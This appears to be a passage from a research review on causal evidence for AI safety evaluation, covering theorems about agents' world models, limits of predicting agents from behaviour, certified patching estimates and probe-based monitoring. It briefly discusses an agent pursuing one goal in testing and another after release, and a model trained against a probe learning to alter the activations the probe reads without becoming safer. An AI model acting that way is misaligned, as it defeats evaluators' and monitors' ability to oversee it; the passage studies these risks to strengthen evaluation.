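The same reweighting works for a probe's accuracy, so level 1 results can sometimes carry over too. Joshi and colleagues suggest using transportability to predict, before editing a model, which prompts the edit will work on, but they present this as an open research question.

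### What robust behaviour reveals about an agent

Many distribution shifts are equivalent to interventions. For instance, a hospital that starts vaccinating all its patients sets one variable, vaccination, and so changes how many of them have infections. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an AI system needs causal knowledge, not just good habits learned from data, to cope with enough of these shifts.

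In their setting, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. A shift sets a variable to a constant or changes its value by a fixed rule, such as adding 1 or swapping yes and no. Random mixtures of these shifts are also allowed, and the agent knows which shift has occurred. If its decisions are optimal under every such shift, those decisions determine the causal diagram and all the probabilities for the variables that affect its utility. The theorem has these assumptions:

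- The variables include all common causes.
- The best decision depends on the distribution of the environment.
- The decision does not affect the environmental variables that determine utility.
- We know the utility function.
- The environment is not one of a set of exceptions with measure zero. In one exception, a variable changes the spread of an outcome but not its average, so it never affects the best decision.

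The proof finds the points at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose an agent decides whether to give patients an antibiotic. Treating an infected patient is worth 1, treating an uninfected patient is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The agent can't see who is infected. We want to know p, the share of patients who would be infected if everyone were vaccinated.

1. Vaccinate everyone. Treating is now worth p − (1 − p) on average. If the agent doesn't treat, p is at most 1/2.
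2. Consider a second shift, in which everyone is vaccinated and also infected. The agent treats.
3. Apply the first shift with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. Treating is worth 1 − 2q(1 − p).
4. Find the value of q at which the agent stops treating. If it is 0.625, then p = 0.2.

Now suppose a similar procedure with nobody vaccinated gives 0.6. We have then learned entirely from decisions about antibiotics that vaccination reduces infections from 60% to 20%.

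Real agents are not optimal, but Richens and Everitt show that we can still recover an approximate causal model if an agent's average utility is always within a small amount δ of the best possible. For small δ, the model's errors grow in proportion to δ, and we may miss weak causal links. Conversely, they prove that an approximate causal model is enough to find nearly optimal decisions under these shifts. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the main result to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot that moves and uses tools in a factory.

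The theorem limits what developers can promise a safety evaluator. If a system's training data do not determine which of two variables affects the other, no training method can guarantee good decisions under every shift in those variables unless the developers add experiments or assumptions.

The theorem is less useful for reassurance because it assumes that the agent performs well under every shift. An evaluator who had shown that would already have most of the guarantee she wanted. If she has tested only a few shifts, she can infer only part of the agent's causal model, and the agent may still fail under the shifts she hasn't tested.

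### New goals instead of new environments

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about agents that can achieve many different goals in one environment. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can observe it fully, can reach every state from every other, and doesn't act at random.

Their method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose we want to know how often a robot's repair attempt succeeds. The robot can press a left button and then make n attempts with at most k successes, or press a right button and make n attempts with more than k successes. A competent robot presses the button that gives it the better chance. By varying k and seeing where the robot switches buttons, we can estimate the probability P that one attempt succeeds. The error is at most

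√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the maximum number of steps in the goals the agent can achieve, and δ is its failure rate compared with an optimal agent. If P is 1/2 and δ is 10%, the error is at most 0.11 for goals with 51 steps and 0.05 for goals with 201 steps. An agent that plans only one step ahead need not have a world model.

In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered accurate probabilities on average, even though the agent failed completely at some goals. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) later proved a version that requires only good average performance and allows agents to act at random.

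Richens, Abel and colleagues hope that evaluators will extract world models from capable agents and use them to check plans for safety. More capable agents would give more accurate models. However, the probabilities recovered from an agent's behaviour describe how each state leads to the next, and they generally don't show which of two variables in the same state affects the other, so evaluators may learn less than they need.

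Nayebi also shows that these probabilities do not generally determine level 3 quantities, even if the agent is optimal. The exception is a deterministic environment. For example, if a medical agent chose perfectly among drugs by their survival rates, we still could not tell from its choices whether its model distinguishes a drug that does nothing from one that saves half the patients and kills the other half.

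### Causal knowledge and goals

None of these theorems shows that an agent has good goals. Richens and Everitt assume that we know the agent's utility function, and Richens, Abel and colleagues assume that we know which goal it is pursuing. In the antibiotic example, an agent that aimed to harm patients would have the same causal knowledge as the helpful agent and would switch decisions at the same value of q, but in the opposite direction.

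An evaluator who is wrong about the agent's goal may also be wrong about what it knows. Suppose the agent gives half as much weight to treating an uninfected patient as the evaluator thinks. It will switch at q = 0.83 instead of 0.625, and she will conclude that the infection rate among vaccinated patients in its model is 40%, when the rate in its model is actually 20%. She could detect her mistake about the goal by giving the agent groups of patients with known infection rates. But if the agent pursues one goal during testing and another after release, these tests will reveal only the first.

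### Predicting an agent in a new environment

An evaluator usually sees an agent in one environment and wants to know what it will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much the evaluator can infer. The paper assumes that the agent acts as if it has a structural causal model of the world and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility in that model. It also assumes that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the observed environment.

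In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In the observed environment, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure level whichever treatment they get. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone to this level. Two models that fit all the observations give opposite predictions for these patients.

| | Recovery with treatment 0 | Recovery with treatment 1 |
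|---|---|---|
| Observed environment | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI will choose treatment 1 if it has the first model and treatment 0 if it has the second, but the evaluator cannot tell which model it has.

She can still work out a range. The second drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients who already had this blood pressure. Of all patients, 40% have this level and recover with treatment 1, and 20% have it and recover with treatment 0. The other 60% never had this level, so the AI's model could make any prediction about them. If it predicts that all of them would recover with treatment 0 and none with treatment 1, treatment 1 is worse by 0.4. In the opposite case, it is better by 0.8.

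When the agent has no other information about the patient, the general lower bound on the advantage of decision d over decision d* is

P_d(z, Y = 1) + P_d*(z, Y = 0) − 1

Here z is the value that the shift imposes, Y = 1 is a good outcome, and the subscript is the decision taken. If this number is positive for some alternative d, the evaluator can rule out d*. If it isn't positive for any alternative, there is a model under which d* is the best choice, so she can't rule it out. In the medical example, she can't rule out either treatment.

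The bounds get weaker as the assumptions become more realistic.

| What the evaluator assumes | Lower bound on the advantage of treatment 1 |
|---|---|
| The AI's model is exactly right in the observed environment | −0.40 |
| The model's probabilities are within a distance of 0.1 of the right ones | −0.55 |
| The AI pursues a substitute for recovery that is present in at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 |
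| The AI's goal may have no connection to recovery | −1 |
| The shift affects blood pressure in some unknown way | −1 |

A bound of −1 provides no information, because utility ranges from 0 to 1. The last two rows are therefore the most important for safety. Without some assumption about the agent's goal, past behaviour rules out no decision in the new environment. The same is true if the evaluator knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how.

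Bellot and colleagues also ask whether evaluators could tell if an agent's decisions are fair according to its own model. For counterfactual fairness, they prove that behaviour never settles this. Any observed behaviour is compatible with a perfectly fair model and with a very unfair one. For harm, the observed outcomes do limit the possibilities, as they did in drug trials. (The limits printed in the paper appear to be for a different quantity, the share of cases that would turn out well under both decisions.)

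The evaluator in the medical example already had level 2 evidence about the treatments, since she knew what would happen under each one, but she lacked evidence about setting blood pressure. An evaluator therefore has to ask which variables the experiments changed, not just whether there were any. Bellot and colleagues prove that observing the agent in more environments, where other people have set some of the relevant variables, can narrow the range. A partial causal diagram can narrow it too.

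### Certifying an average

Interpretability researchers have a more basic problem when they estimate a patching effect from a limited number of prompts. They may also watch the results come in and stop when the score looks good. Asiaee addresses both problems with certified interventional fidelity, a method for putting valid confidence limits on such scores. The researcher first states the estimand:

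θ = E[Y(X, I)]

X is an input and I is an intervention, each drawn from its own stated distribution, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. In a patching study, X could be a pair of prompts, I the choice of attention heads to patch, and Y the share of the original behaviour that the patch restores.

If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that the observed average is within this distance of θ:

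√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

To get within 0.05 with 95% confidence, she needs ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²), or 738 tests. To get within 0.01, she needs 18,445. These numbers do not depend on the size of the network.

These intervals are valid only if she looks once, at the end. Asiaee provides wider intervals that remain valid however often she checks. With 2,000 tests, the margin is 0.030 if she looks once and 0.070 if she can stop at any time. A more sophisticated method narrows the interval when the scores vary little. It rejects a possible value of θ if a gambler betting against that value would have made a large enough profit. In the GPT-2 experiments, this reduced the margin from about 0.070 to about 0.005.

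Those experiments used indirect object identification, the task of naming who received the drink. Asiaee patched circuits of 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 attention heads into corrupted runs. On average, each restored between 96% and 97% of the original behaviour. The betting method took 102 tests to certify that the 13-head circuit restored at least 90%, and 357 to certify 95%. The simpler method needed 1,875 tests to certify 90%.

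The three-head circuit and the other three circuits also passed both thresholds. The certificates are therefore strong evidence that each set of heads is enough to restore most of the behaviour, but they don't help identify which set is "the" mechanism. Asiaee acknowledges that the method addresses estimation and doesn't solve the identification problem.

A certificate also covers only the stated inputs and interventions. Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits, including one that kept half of the 512 units in a layer. When each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped with its value from another image, this version and the original network agreed 99% of the time, and 252 tests were enough to certify at least 95% agreement. With a 50% chance, they agreed only 69% of the time. Someone who read only "certified at 95%" would not know how often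 units were swapped in the test.

Even within the stated conditions, the certificate covers only an average. A patch that restored the behaviour perfectly on 19 out of 20 prompts and not at all on the other would score 0.95. That may be good enough for a scientific explanation, but attackers will look for the prompt where it fails. Asiaee's method can find failures sooner because it lets researchers concentrate on interventions that are likely to fail. The results are then reweighted, so the certificate still describes the average over the original distribution.

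The formula for the number of tests is the same at every level. A developer could also estimate a probe's accuracy to within 0.05 with 738 randomly chosen, correctly labelled conversations. Patching would measure something different, but with no more statistical certainty.

### Where lower-level evidence is enough

Some safety tasks involve only a level 1 question. A company that wants to flag harmful conversations needs a signal that predicts harm, whether or not the model uses it. The disconnected unit in the three-unit network would be a perfect monitor of the input, even though it has no effect on the output. The study of probes for monitoring Gemini models was about this kind of signal.

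| Safety task | Level of the question | Evidence needed | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag harmful conversations | 1 | The monitor's error rates on representative conversations | New kinds of conversation, or users who learn to evade it |
| Make a model refuse more harmful requests | 2 | A trial of the proposed change | Requests unlike those in the trial |
| Find out what caused one harmful answer | 3 | Reruns with the saved input and random draws | The wrong choice of what to change |

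Controlling behaviour requires level 2 evidence, and an accurate probe is a poor substitute. Joshi and colleagues cite Tan and others (2024), who found that a probe read a property accurately but steering along the same direction did not reliably change behaviour. Steering and prompting are both interventions, so Pearl's hierarchy does not rank one above the other. A developer who wants more refusals has to test both on the same requests, including harmless ones that the model should answer.

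Level 2 evidence from the wrong intervention can also be less useful than a simpler fact. Hase and colleagues found that the layer they edited predicted an edit's success much better than the patching results did.

Probes may even find knowledge that an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal. Richens, Abel and colleagues point out that an agent could have a good world model but plan badly. Their method might then fail to recover the model from the agent's decisions, while a probe of its activations might succeed.

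A level 1 guarantee becomes fragile when people or training processes respond to the measurement. Suppose a probe detects requests for dangerous chemistry mainly through technical vocabulary. It may work well until users learn to avoid those words. If developers train the chatbot to keep the probe's score low, the chatbot may learn to change the activations that the probe reads without becoming safer. The developers then need to know what will happen when someone sets the signal. This is a level 2 question, as it was in the earlier example of a policy that learned to write longer responses.

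### Is success on practical tasks enough?

Some interpretability researchers think the field should worry less about whether its explanations are correct. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and others (2025) recommend choosing proxy tasks on which success would mean progress towards the ultimate goal, and judging methods by how well they perform on those tasks. A proxy task might be to detect planted deception in a test model. On this view, if a probe does this better than a detailed causal analysis, researchers should use the probe.

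This view is a good response to some of the problems with earlier research. A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately and have features with convincing descriptions without helping anyone make a model safer. Testing the autoencoder on a practical task would reveal this.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task matters only if it carries over to the real one. Several internal explanations might account for the same success on the proxy, and some might not hold in deployment. For example, a probe trained on planted deception might detect deception, or it might detect the style of the researchers' deceptive examples. To conclude that the probe will work on real deception, researchers have to rule out the second explanation. Joshi and colleagues call this an identifiability requirement. They cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and others in which probes based on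 sparse autoencoders failed under distribution shift, and argue that the training data had not determined which features should generalise.

They also give an example of how theory can predict a failure before deployment. Sparse shift autoencoders learn from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. If their assumptions hold, they provably recover the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the autoencoders can't separate them. A developer can check for this before relying on the "sentiment" feature to monitor texts about a new topic.

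The reply shows that pragmatists need an assumption about how the proxy relates to the real task, but not that this assumption has to be about the model's internal mechanisms. The developer who tested 3,000 random prompts only had to assume that future prompts would resemble past ones. If she tests the probe on examples of deception from several independent sources, written in different styles, she can also rule out many of the alternative explanations without knowing how the model works.

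Identifying a mechanism would not guarantee safety either. If researchers proved that a chatbot refuses requests through one particular circuit, they would still need to know how that circuit responds to new kinds of request. They could use the mechanism to decide what to test. This is most valuable when representative examples do not exist, as with future models' attempts to deceive their developers.

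Joshi and colleagues accept that practical success may be enough for exploration, but they demand identifiability for safety-critical uses, where developers need to know why a method works and when it will stop working. I think they have the better argument about safety-critical uses, though a developer may have to act before anyone can meet that demand.

### What higher-level evidence costs

A probe reads activations that the model has already computed, so it adds little computation. Patching requires extra runs, and Joshi and colleagues add that researchers may need people to interpret the outputs after each intervention. They expect identifiability results to reduce some of this work, because a proof that certain data are sufficient can replace experiments, whatever the size of the model.

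The number of runs needed rises quickly when researchers don't know where to look. GPT-2 Small, a small model from 2019, has 144 attention heads. To estimate the average effect of patching each head to within 0.05, with 95% confidence that all 144 estimates are that accurate, a researcher using the simplest correction for multiple comparisons needs 1,732 prompts per head, or about 250,000 patched runs. These runs would still not cover the 10,296 pairs of heads, and backup heads can make the effects of single heads misleading.

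A developer could instead use 250,000 runs to test the complete model on randomly chosen prompts. If it never failed, she could be 95% confident that its failure rate on such prompts was below about 1 in 83,000. Someone would have to grade all the answers, but this test would be the better use of the runs for deciding whether to release the model to the same kinds of user. If the model did fail, she would have a reason to run interventions, starting with the prompts on which it failed.
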